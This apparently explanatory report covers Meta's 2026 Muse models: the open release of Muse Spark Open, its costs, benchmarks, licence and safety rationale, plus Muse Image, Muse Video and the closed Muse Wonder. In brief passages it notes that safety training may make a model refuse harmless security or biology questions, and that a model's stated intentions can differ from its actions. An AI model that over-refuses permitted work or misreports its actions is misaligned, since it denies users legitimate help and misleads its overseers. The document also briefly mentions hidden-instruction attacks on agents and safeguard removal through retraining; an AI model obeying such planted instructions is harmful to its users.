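On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had promised the release in August, five days after version 1.2 came out as a closed model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion used for each token. The model is about twice the size of Llama 4 Maverick and 27 times the size of Muse Glimmer. Its context window is a million tokens, the same as the closed version's.

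The model accepts text, images, documents, audio and video with sound, and it answers in text. Meta built it mainly for programming and for long tasks that an agent carries out alone. According to a post by Meta's PyTorch team, which makes software for training neural networks, the model can browse the web, operate a computer or phone, and divide a job among subagents. It also writes a separate commentary on what it is about to do. The team says this lets users "always know what it's doing and why". That claim is too strong, because a model's stated intentions can differ from its actions.

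People can download the weights from Hugging Face, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Seven hosting companies, including Groq and Together AI, offered the model through their own APIs on the first day. Most developers will probably use it through a hosting company, since few own a machine that can run it.

### What Meta changed before opening the model

The model card on Hugging Face says that the additional training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". The closed version runs behind Meta's filters, which the open version doesn't have. Meta advises developers to add their own guardrails.

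Muse Spark Open scores only one point below Muse Spark 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. The title of the PyTorch post, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, confirms that 1.2 is the right version to compare it with. Extra safety training can damage a model's other abilities, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that many observers suspected this had happened, because Muse Spark Open came out six weeks after the closed version 1.3 and scored well below it. Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, thinks they were comparing it with the wrong version.

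In April, Axios's sources said that Meta would keep "some pieces" out of its open versions, and SiliconANGLE guessed that this meant fewer experts, fewer parameters or less training. Muse Spark Open does not fit any of those guesses well. Removing a large share of the experts or parameters would almost certainly have lowered the model's index score by more than one point, and Meta added training rather than cutting it. A one-point difference is too small to prove that the model lost anything, but the index might miss some kinds of loss. For example, a model with more safety training may refuse more harmless questions about security or biology, and few of the index's tests would detect that.

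Meta held back its filters and monitoring, and the post-training that went into version 1.3. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as 1.3, so the two differ only in their post-training. A company with good training data could start from the published weights and try to reach the level of 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, had reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would open version 1.3. Meta has now, in effect, opened the part that took the most computing power to make, assuming its use of computing power followed the usual pattern.

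### Running it on two or four Mac Studios

Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as a model that people could run at home on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. These machines suit large models because the processor and the graphics unit share one pool of memory. With the M5 Ultra chip, that pool can be as large as 512 gigabytes, much more than a consumer graphics card has.

The model takes up about 1,632 gigabytes in its original form, with two bytes per parameter. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) puts the four-bit copy at about 493 gigabytes, or 4.8 bits per parameter. At exactly four bits per parameter, the copy would take up 408 gigabytes and fit on one Mac Studio. However, the format Apple used, NVFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 459 gigabytes. The remaining difference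 is probably due to a few sensitive parts of the model being kept at higher precision. The 493-gigabyte copy would leave a single Mac Studio only 19 gigabytes for the operating system and the model's intermediate results, which is too little, so Apple divided the model between machines.

This is expensive for a home computer. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* lists a 512-gigabyte machine from the previous generation at $11,699, and two at that price would cost more than $23,000.

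Memory also limits how fast the model can write, because the computer has to read every active parameter to produce a token. At four bits each, 42 billion parameters come to 21 gigabytes. The M5 Ultra can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so one machine, if it could hold the model, would produce at most

1,200 / 21 ≈ 57 tokens per second.

At the actual 4.8 bits per parameter, each token needs about 25 gigabytes and the limit falls to about 47.

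Apple tried two ways of dividing the work. The simpler one, pipeline parallelism, puts the first half of the model's layers on one machine and the second half on the other. When there is only one user, each machine waits while the other works, so the limit stays at 47 tokens per second. Tensor parallelism divides every layer between the machines, which then read their shares at the same time. This raises the limit to about 95 on two machines and 189 on four.

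The measured speeds are much lower. Apple got 24.99 tokens per second on two machines with 8,192 tokens of context. KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) reports that it got 36.73 on four machines with the same context length. Doubling the number of machines therefore made the model only 47 per cent faster.

These two figures give a rough idea of where the time goes. They correspond to 40.0 and 27.2 milliseconds per token. Suppose that Apple used tensor parallelism both times, and that the time consists of some work that the machines can share, *a*, and a delay that stays the same however many there are, *b*. Then

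a/2 + b = 40.0 and a/4 + b = 27.2,

which gives a = 51.2 and b = 14.4 milliseconds. On four machines, the fixed delay takes up more than half of the time. Even an unlimited number of Mac Studios could not get past about 69 tokens per second.

Much of the fixed delay probably comes from communication. With tensor parallelism, the machines have to combine their partial results within each layer before any of them can continue. They do this over a Thunderbolt 5 cable using RDMA, which Apple explains moves data directly from one machine's memory to another's. Geerling found that RDMA cut the delay for each transfer from 300 microseconds to under 50 on the previous generation of machines. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would wait 160 times per token, adding up to less than 8 milliseconds with RDMA and 48 without it. Apple's two machines took less than 48 milliseconds to produce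 the whole token.

The shared work also takes longer than the simple calculation predicts. On two machines it took about 25.6 milliseconds, although each machine should be able to read its 12.7 gigabytes in under 11 milliseconds. Programs rarely reach a chip's maximum memory speed, and the machines also have to do the arithmetic and read the stored results for earlier tokens.

Apple points out that 36 tokens per second is well above people's reading speed. That standard suits a chatbot better than an agent, which writes a lot that nobody reads. A programming job that takes 100,000 tokens would last over an hour on two machines and about 45 minutes on four, not counting the time the model needs to process the files. Meta tried jobs like this entirely on Mac Studios. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an iPhone app for the social network Mastodon. It also operated a video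 editing program, searching footage frame by frame for the best moments and cropping them.

The model is easier to fit in a data centre, where a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, the kind Maverick needed, would have enough memory for the four-bit copy. Meta also supplied faster kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on Nvidia and AMD chips. Some run almost four times as fast as the ones they replace. On AMD's MI350 chip, however, the whole model ran only 3 per cent faster, presumably because those operations had taken up little of the total time.

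### Comparison with other open models

Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark Open 39 points in October. The other scores in the table come from the same version of its index. 凤凰网's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported all of them except Mistral's, which is from Lambert.

| Model | Maker | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI, China | 45 |
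| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group, China | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (weights not yet released) | Mistral, France | 38 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also ranked above Meta's model. The headline of the Chinese article is a question about whether America's strongest open model would rank only seventh in China. Kimi K3 had been available since July 16 and GLM-5.3 since August 18, so Meta was still behind models that were two or three months old. Lambert nevertheless considers the release important. Without it and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert estimates that the week's releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

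Muse Spark Open compares less well with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. In August, that model came within two points of Muse Spark 1.2 on the index with about a thirtieth as many parameters, although Artificial Analysis may have adjusted the index between the two tests. Apple ran it at full precision on a single Mac Studio, using no more than 68 gigabytes of memory. The difference in computation is smaller, because Qwen uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token and Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion. But memory is usually the deciding factor in choosing a model to run at home, and Qwen needs far less of it.

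Lambert still expects many developers to choose Meta's model. Lambert says Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. Muse Spark Open also seems good enough for the agents that companies have recently begun to build on open models. Lambert thinks open models became useful for that work with GLM 5.2, and Muse Spark Open is better than GLM 5.2.

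### Why 39 is not a fall from 52

The score of 39 is not directly comparable with the first Muse Spark's 52 because the two come from different sets of tests. In April, Artificial Analysis's index included GPQA Diamond, the original Humanity's Last Exam and an older set of command-line tasks. By late October, it had dropped all three. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests for that month, most of them harder versions or replacements, such as a smaller selection from Humanity's Last Exam and a newer edition of the command-line tasks.

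The firm had revised the index twice in early September alone. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates version 4.2 to September 4 and version 4.3 to September 7. The revisions lowered Muse Spark 1.2's score from 57 points on September 2 to about 40 in October, if Lambert's one-point difference is right, although Meta had not changed the model.

The firm's more recent estimate for the April model, whose weights Meta had refused to release, is 31. Muse Spark Open scores about eight points higher.

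### The "most capable US open-weight model"

In a post on the day of the release, Wang called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026). This was true at the time, and Lambert, who criticises Meta on other points, agreed that it was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

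The lead lasted at most seven weeks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to work out how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones. By then, the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The best open model from any country was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. Wang's claim included the words "to date", so later events did not make it false, but it was out of date by December.

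### The Muse Model License

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open, the Muse Model License, with what it calls "limited commercial terms", whereas Muse Glimmer came with the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

| | Muse Model License | Apache 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial use | Free for many developers, but hosting companies above a revenue limit need a separate agreement | Free for everyone |
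| Branding | Products must display "Built with Muse" | No branding, though existing notices must stay |
| Purposes | Only those that Meta's acceptable use policy allows | Any |
| The model's answers | The same conditions apply | No conditions |

The revenue limit is aimed at companies that sell access to the model, and it lets Meta ask for a share of their income. Published accounts differ on the amount. The news site Implicator puts it at $20 million in any 12 months, while Lambert gives $20 million a month. A hosting company with $100 million in annual revenue would need Meta's agreement under the first reading but not under the second. Lambert adds that the limit counts a company's entire revenue, so a large firm cannot avoid it by earning little from this model. Companies may use the model for their own research and internal applications.

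The new limit affects many more companies than Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users did, including some that have little to do with social media or AI assistants.

The condition on answers could cause trouble for developers who want to train other models on them. Meta explicitly allows this with Muse Glimmer, but Lambert thinks it is legally unclear with Muse Spark Open, because the branding and revenue terms may also apply to the new model. Licensing is simpler for compressed or altered copies. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a set of compressed files for ordinary computers, carries the same Muse licence as the original.

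Lambert says the acceptable use policy alone makes the model "extremely not open-source" by the traditional standard, but expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Almost nobody complies with display requirements like "Built with Muse". Licences have not yet determined which models people adopt, but Lambert considers a complicated one an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. That seems right for large customers, whose lawyers read such terms before anyone can build on a model.

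### Why Meta could open it in October

In May, Wang called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing", but five months later Meta released a more capable open model from the same line.

Meta said it gave the model more safety training, tested it under its scaling framework and found that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It put detailed results in the model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it said would be "available soon". In April, Meta had also released a model before publishing its safety report, but it could still have changed or withdrawn that model.

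The extra training addresses weaknesses that Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* had identified, including attackers who adapt their requests and malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. A model that refuses more reliably on its own is safer when a developer adds no filters. This will matter for a large share of users, who will reach the model through hosting companies with varying standards.

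It helps much less against someone who retrains the model. On the day of the release, the PyTorch team published support for retraining Muse Spark Open with its own tools, which have legitimate uses such as adapting the model to a company's code. The model's size is some protection, since the weights alone take up 1.6 terabytes at full precision and ordinary training needs several times that much memory. This would stop most individuals but not a state or a well-funded group.

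The decision therefore depends on how dangerous the model would be after an attacker retrained it, which the April framework required Meta to test before any open release. Meta assessed version 1.1 in July under that framework, then called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but by October had renamed it the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The October announcement does not mention any change to the thresholds.

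If the thresholds stayed the same, Meta must have concluded that the model posed no more than a moderate risk, even without its filters and with attackers free to retrain it. That would be surprising, because Meta could not rule out a high risk in two domains for the earlier version 1.1 before safeguards. The announcement says that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Strong refusals would be enough to justify that claim without showing how the model behaves after retraining.

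A better argument for the release is that other open models had caught up. Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July, had nearly matched the April Muse Spark on the practical virology test. By October, several Chinese models were stronger overall than Muse Spark Open. Anyone who wanted to misuse a capable model already had several to choose from, so Meta's release probably added little danger. The April framework mostly ruled out this argument, but Meta had already used it for Muse Glimmer. It also explains the change since May more convincingly than the extra training does.

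Outside commentators paid more attention to the model's scores and licence than to its risks. Lambert described the new training as a way to "shore up safety behaviors" with a small loss in performance, and said the licence was most likely to hold the model back.

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Wang said that Meta would keep publishing good open models but would not open its most capable ones, according to 新浪网's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), which relays a report by The Next Web. He gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Performance sounds more like a commercial reason, since high performance also makes a closed model worth paying for.

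## Mango is released as Muse Image and Muse Video

On July 7, 2026, Meta released Muse Image, a model that makes and edits pictures. It also previewed Muse Video, which generates short clips with sound, but did not yet release it to the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) calls them the first media generation models from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Noqta's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Debuts Muse Image and Muse Video AI Models* (2026) adds that Meta had relied on outside suppliers such as Midjourney.

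People could use Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and in WhatsApp in some countries. Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026) mentions more than 30 new picture effects in the apps. The model was free for what Meta called "everyday creation", and heavier users could pay for one of the subscriptions Meta had introduced in May. Fortune (2026) wrote two days later that Meta had released both models, but Meta had released only Muse Image.

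### The link to Mango

Meta's post does not use the name Mango. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that it was the original codename of Muse Image.

Mango's link to Muse Video is a fairly safe inference. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Mango as a single model for images and video, and Meta built Muse Video on the same pre-trained base as Muse Image. Training one base in two directions would explain how one codename led to two products. Some retellings of the Journal's report confused the number of models. Geo News' *Meta likely working on three image and video generation AI models* gives three in its headline, but the article describes only one of them as a model for images and video.

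Meta had told its staff that Mango would come out in the first half of 2026. Muse Image missed that target by a week. Muse Video missed it by more. In July, Meta said only that it was "coming soon", and The Next Web, in *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model*, expected it in the coming months. Avocado, which had the same target, came out more than two months before the deadline.

### How Muse Image handles a request

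A simple image generator turns the prompt directly into a picture. Muse Image works more like a reasoning language model.

Muse Image starts by reasoning in text about what the prompt requires. It can search the web for facts and reference pictures it needs. If part of the picture has to be exact, it can write and run a short program and use the result as a reference. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta launches image generation model with coding, search capabilities*, gives the example of a script that turns a spreadsheet into a graph. Muse Image then generates a draft and compares it with the request. It can correct a small detail, start again or go back to one of its tools.

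Meta used reinforcement learning to teach the model to search and write code. The company says it did not design the checking and revising, and that this behavior appeared during the same training because revised pictures were better and earned higher rewards. Meta must still have built a system that let the model look at its own draft and continue working, so the training probably produced the habit of using that ability.

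In one of Meta's examples, the user asks for a glossy magazine page that proves the formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. The first draft left out the division slash, and Muse Image corrected the formula to S = n(n + 1)/2. Without the slash, a reader could take the 2 as a multiplier and get 40 instead of 10 for the numbers 1 to 4. The error doesn't make the page less attractive, so a model that checked only the look of its drafts would miss it.

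### A picture with a working QR code

Another of Meta's demonstrations shows more of the steps. The user wants a comic-style picture of a woman at a machine learning conference scanning a working QR code on a poster. A QR code stores text as a grid of dark and light squares. An image model can easily draw something that looks like one, but a phone cannot read it if too many squares are wrong.

1. Muse Image plans a wide picture in the style of *manhwa*, or Korean comics.
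2. It generates a real QR code for the address of Meta's AI site.
3. It opens the resulting file to confirm that the code scans.
4. It draws the scene with the code on the conference poster.
5. It notices that the woman is looking at the poster instead of her phone, and redraws her pose and expression while trying to leave the code alone.

The model's second step also covers error correction, the spare data that lets a phone reconstruct damaged squares. The address has 15 characters. The smallest standard QR code, 21 squares by 21, can hold 17 characters of this kind at the lowest level of protection, which tolerates damage to about 7 per cent of the code. At the next level, which tolerates about 15 per cent, it can hold only 14, so this address would need a 25-by-25 grid. Stronger protection is useful here because the model later redraws the code as part of an illustration and may distort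 some squares. Meta does not say which level the model used.

In the published log, Muse Image tests the code in the third step, before putting it into the picture, and the log shows no second test after the redrawing. The last entry includes a note about keeping the code's details intact, but that is only the model's description of its own work. Meta also selected the example, so it does not show how often such requests succeed.

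### More reasoning or more drafts

Muse Image makes better pictures when it uses more computing power on a request. Meta measured this with ratings from people who compared pictures, and found an approximately logarithmic relationship:

R = a + b log₂(C)

Here R is the rating, C is the computing power spent on the picture, and *b* is the number of points each doubling adds. If *b* were 20, for example, eight times as much computing power would raise the rating by 60 points. The next 60 points would require another eightfold increase, or 64 times the original amount. C includes the computing power used for both the text the model writes while reasoning and the pictures it generates. Deutscher attributes the benefit to more hardware, but a user could get the same benefit from the same hardware by waiting longer.

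An older way to spend extra computing power is best-of-N, in which a model makes several drafts of a picture and keeps the best one. Meta found that this helped at first but soon stopped making much difference. Simple statistics partly explain why. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a normal distribution and the model can always identify the best one.

| Number of drafts | Expected quality of the best one, in standard deviations above the average | Gain from the last doubling |
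| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 |

Each doubling requires twice as many new drafts as the previous one and improves the results less. The drafts also share the model's gaps in knowledge. If the model hasn't learned what a new product looks like, the product will probably be wrong in all 16 drafts, whereas one web search could solve the problem. Meta found that reasoning and tools worked especially well together.

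These results come from Meta's internal ablations, experiments in which researchers switch off one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. They are good evidence that search, revision and longer reasoning all help Muse Image, but they do not show how it compares with other companies' models, some of which may use similar methods.

### What Meta disclosed about the architecture

Meta published much less about how it built the two models than about what Muse Image does. Its post does not give their size, type of architecture, training data or the computing power used to train them. Some image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, a method called diffusion, and others produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Meta writes that Muse Image uses "visual tokens" for generation, which sounds like the second method, but diffusion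 models can also divide a picture into tokens.

The connection with Muse Spark is also vague. Meta says the two models can share tools and plan together. Deutscher says Muse Image calls on Muse Spark when a request needs more programming than it can manage alone, such as turning pictures into a website or a video game. In one demonstration, the system drew six pictures of a pet cat at different ages and built them into a number puzzle that runs in a web browser. Presumably Muse Image supplied the pictures and Muse Spark wrote most of the game.

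In other demonstrations, it is hard to tell which model does what. Meta describes the reasoning as part of Muse Image's chain of thought. But the log of a request for an infographic about the Moon's formation includes the phrase "drafting the exact prompt for the image generator", which suggests that the planner and the generator are separate. Muse Spark may have been the planner there, with Muse Image as one of its tools. Meta does not say whether Muse Image started from Muse Spark's weights or only works alongside it.

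### Rankings by human preference

The main outside evidence of quality comes from Arena, the site called LMArena at the time of the Llama 4 dispute. It converts visitors' votes between pairs of unnamed models into ratings on a scale like that of chess. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57 per cent of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 per cent, so a higher-ranked model can still lose often to a lower-ranked one.

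On July 5, two days before the launch, Muse Image was second in all three image rankings that Meta reported: making a picture from text, editing one picture, and combining several pictures. Noqta gives it 1,280 points for making pictures from text, behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2. That score is hard to interpret without GPT Image 2's, because only the difference between ratings predicts how people will vote.

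These are strong results for the lab's first image model, and three second places make it less likely that the model just got lucky on one kind of task. But Meta does not say whether Arena's visitors judged the exact version it later released. That was the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, whose advertised score came from a special chat version. The votes also measure which picture people prefer, which is not always the more accurate one. Few voters will check the dates in an infographic or try to scan a QR code, so the ranking may understate the benefit of Muse Image's tool use. On the other hand, the ranking does not penalize models for being slower or more expensive.

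Muse Video ranked third for generating video from text. Meta said the model was competitive in following prompts, visual quality and consistency over time, but acknowledged that it still had trouble matching sound to video and showing physically accurate fast movement.

Meta's sample clips touch on these difficulties. In one, a man juggles three oranges, adds a fourth and drops them all. In another, a duck leads her ducklings over a kerb, and the prompt states several times that there must be exactly five ducklings throughout. Video models can lose or duplicate objects as a scene changes, and the length of that instruction suggests that its writer expected this problem. Fortune called the two models' results impressive, but Meta chose the clips in its post.

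### The withdrawn Instagram feature

Muse Image can combine several reference pictures, including pictures of people. At launch, Meta let users supply these references by typing @ and the name of a public Instagram account. Users could make pictures of friends or well-known creators from what those people had posted. Engadget put the feature in its headline, *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt*, and The Next Web called it the most notable part of the release.

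Meta switched this feature on by default for public accounts, so anyone who did not want strangers to use their posts this way had to turn it off in their settings. *Meta removes feature that let users generate AI images from public Instagram* (Hall, 2026) reports that the default upset users. Hall's publication, 9to5Mac, had told readers on July 9 which two Instagram settings to change.

Meta removed the feature on July 10, three days after announcing it. The company said in a statement that it had meant to offer "a useful creative tool" and give people control. It also admitted that the feature had "missed the mark" (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*).

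The objection was strong because someone who makes an account public agrees to let strangers see their photographs, but not to let them use those photographs to make invented scenes. An opt-out gives little control in a feature's first days, because most people have not yet heard of it. It also leaves the choice to the account owner, although the photographs may show friends or children who had no say in it.

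Meta withdrew only this way of using Muse Image. The model stayed available and could still work from uploaded pictures, so a person could save a photograph from a public account and upload it, unless one of Meta's filters blocked the request. Removing the feature made this kind of misuse less convenient and meant that Meta no longer actively invited it, but the model could still depict real people.

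Meta's Content Seal adds an invisible watermark to images to help people recognise them as AI-generated. Meta says the mark survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. The Next Web wrote that every Muse Image picture would carry a watermark, but Meta promises this only for pictures from the Meta AI app and meta.ai. At launch, Meta was previewing a tool that checks for the mark and planned to extend the system to video. A watermark can show that a picture is artificial, but it does little for a person who objects to the picture of them existing at all.

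### Advertising, developers and video by December 2026

Meta expected businesses to use the models from the start. In July it planned to add Muse Image to Advantage+, its AI-based advertising tool, within weeks, so that advertisers could generate campaign images and variations of them. MediaPost's *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite* (2026) also described the addition as coming soon. It is unclear whether or when Meta did so.

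The launch examples show the commercial purpose. In one, the system searches Facebook Marketplace for second-hand furniture and shows six pieces in a photograph of the user's bedroom. In another, it looks up summer fashions and finds matching products to buy. Two of the nine sample videos are advertisements for invented brands. One of them imitates a satisfied customer's home video, in which a woman in a cluttered kitchen praises her kettle. An image or video model fits Meta's business better than a language model in this respect, because it can produce the advertisements Meta is paid to show.

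Later in the year, Meta let outside developers use Muse Image in their products by listing it on the Meta Model API alongside Muse Spark 1.3, the version of the language model released in September. Muse Image remained a closed model.

It is less clear what happened to Muse Video later. On November 5, Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* reported that users could turn a personal Muse avatar into a dancing video, and that the feature was also coming to Instagram Stories. Muse Video is probably the model behind the feature, but making avatars dance is much narrower than general video generation, so the feature does not show that Meta had released the whole model.

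### Whether Mango received an open version

As of December 5, 2026, Meta does not appear to have published weights for Muse Image or Muse Video. Its launch post does not mention an open version, and its developer pages offer Muse Image through the API. By contrast, Meta invites developers to download Muse Spark Open, one of the two open language models that followed Avocado.

Meta also does not appear to have explained the difference. Its stated reason for withholding Muse Spark, which concerned chemical and biological weapons, does not easily apply here. Meta's scaling framework covers only those weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and an image generator is unlikely to pose a high risk in any of the three.

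The more obvious danger is that people could make fake or abusive pictures of real people. The Next Web mentions safeguards against images of child sexual abuse. Publishing the weights would weaken these, as it would have weakened Muse Spark's, and might also let users produce pictures without the watermark. These risks would be a serious reason to keep Mango closed. Meta also has a commercial reason, since the model gives people something to pay for in its apps and could help sell advertising.

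## Muse Wonder stays closed and the fruit codenames end

Axios's sources said in April that some of Meta's largest new models would stay closed. Watermelon, the successor to Avocado, was the first real test of this. Meta released it as Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, without publishing the weights.

### Watermelon before its release

Meta was still planning Watermelon in March, when the New York Times's sources mentioned it. Business Insider reported in July that the model was still in training, but that Alexandr Wang had told employees at an internal meeting it already matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on internal benchmarks. He also said it needed "an order of magnitude more compute" than Avocado, or about ten times as much.

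Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Ten times the computation could therefore mean about 3.2 times as many of each, or a much larger increase in only one. Wang's remark does not show which Meta chose.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weak evidence. Meta chose the tests, and Wang was speaking to his own staff about an unfinished model.

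Meta was also collecting material for Watermelon's post-training. The Information saw a memo in which Maher Saba, a Meta vice president, asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's in-house programming agent. They were encouraged to fix the model's mistakes and submit the corrections. Saba said this feedback had already made Muse Spark 1.1 better at coding, and Meta planned to use the same corrections for Watermelon. Such corrections are useful training data because they pair a model's mistakes on real work with a professional's fixes. Meta was also giving outside developers discounted prices in exchange for similar material.

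Zuckerberg was more cautious than Wang. In September he told the Sources podcast that Watermelon was "a significantly more advanced pre-train" and would ship soon, but would not commit when asked whether it would reach the frontier, The Next Web reported.

### The October release

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta trained at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre in Ohio. Euronews' *What to know about Meta’s new ‘Wonder’ AI models* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling Wonder "our largest and most capable model yet".

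Developers could use Muse Wonder immediately through the Meta Model API and Muse Code, Meta's programming agent. Only Muse Code subscribers got Muse Wonder Full, presumably the stronger of the two versions. Meta also planned to put Muse Wonder into Muse, the personal agent it had launched in September, starting with paying subscribers. It planned to use Wonder to help develop specialised models for everyone else using Muse. That sounds like distillation, the method Meta used to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark.

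Meta promoted two abilities in particular. With "Active Memory", the model carries important facts about a user from one conversation to the next and retrieves them when a task needs them. With "Active Focus", it keeps working on a difficult task by trying other approaches and recovering from errors, and it checks with the user before any important step. One of Meta's tests for Active Focus, SWE-Marathon, consists of long software projects.

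The launch post also describes an experiment on whether a larger model does better on unfamiliar tasks. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort. At each level, it scored both models separately on the kinds of task it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it had not. More reasoning improved both models' scores on the untargeted tasks by a similar amount. But Wonder Full did better on those tasks than its scores on the targeted ones would suggest, judging by Muse Spark 1.3's results.

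Meta attributes the difference to Wonder's "larger, stronger base models". That is plausible, but the experiment compares only two models, which probably differ in post-training as well as size. Meta also decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar, and outsiders cannot check its choices without the training data.

Three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. It kept Wonder's larger base model closed. If "larger" means total parameters, Wonder has more than Muse Spark Open's 816 billion.

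### What Meta said about the weights

Meta's newsroom announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, explains who can use each model and how, but does not mention weights. Wang addressed open-sourcing on October 15, when Meta released Muse Spark Open. According to Constantin, he said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" and gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons.

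Wang may have cited "capabilities" as a commercial reason, or he may have meant that a more capable model is more dangerous, in which case he gave the same reason twice.

Outsiders could not judge the safety reason from what Meta published at launch. In the newsroom announcement, Meta said it had trained Wonder to protect private information and refuse to help with harmful acts, while still letting security teams use it to find flaws in their own code. Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon".

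The April claim held up. The largest model Meta had released was closed, and Wang had turned an anonymous prediction into a stated policy. His policy applies to Meta's most powerful models, though, whereas Axios had written about its largest. Muse Spark Open is very large, but Meta could open it under Wang's policy because it had a better model.

The rule would also allow Meta to open Wonder later. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 only 71 days after releasing it as a closed model, when version 1.3 and Wonder were already out. Once Wonder is no longer among Meta's most powerful models, "generally not" would no longer apply to it, though the safety objection might.

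European law gives Meta little reason to open Wonder quickly. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the makers of free and open models do not have to give the EU's AI Office certain documentation. However, Constantin notes that the makers of models that pose a systemic risk have to meet every obligation whatever the licence. That category is meant for the most capable models, so opening Wonder would probably not reduce Meta's obligations.

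Wang also said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. Under his policy, the model Meta releases openly will usually be its second-best.

### Prices and distance from the leaders

Wonder costs much more than Meta's earlier models. By November 9, Meta had also added a low-cost model, Muse Ember. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* lists these prices in dollars per million tokens:

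| Model | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Muse Spark Open, through Together AI or Fireworks AI | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Muse Ember | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Wonder's output price is nearly five times that of Muse Spark 1.3. It is still below the $25 to $50 that the leading models cost in July, when Zuckerberg complained about rivals' prices, but much closer to that range than Spark's price is.

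In November, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index and Muse Ember 36. Wonder was 21 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 at its highest effort setting. The first Muse Spark had trailed the leaders by only five points in April, but that was on an older set of tests, so the wider gap does not prove that Meta had fallen further behind.

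Wonder's position also looks somewhat worse than it was because Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder and not Muse Wonder Full, and because Fable 5.2 came out four weeks after Wonder. Neither is likely to explain the 21-point gap. Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, memory and coding, and it may lead on some of them, but Wonder was well short of the frontier on the index's broader mix of tests. The research post compares both models with other companies' models on a wide range of tests, although Constantin writes that Meta published no benchmarks for Wonder.

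If Artificial Analysis did not change the index between October and November, Wonder scored only five points higher than Muse Spark Open, which Meta had given away, and slightly lower than two Chinese models that anyone could download, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. This weakens the idea that Wonder was more capable overall than the open models people could already use. It does not settle whether publishing Wonder would be safe, because the index does not measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

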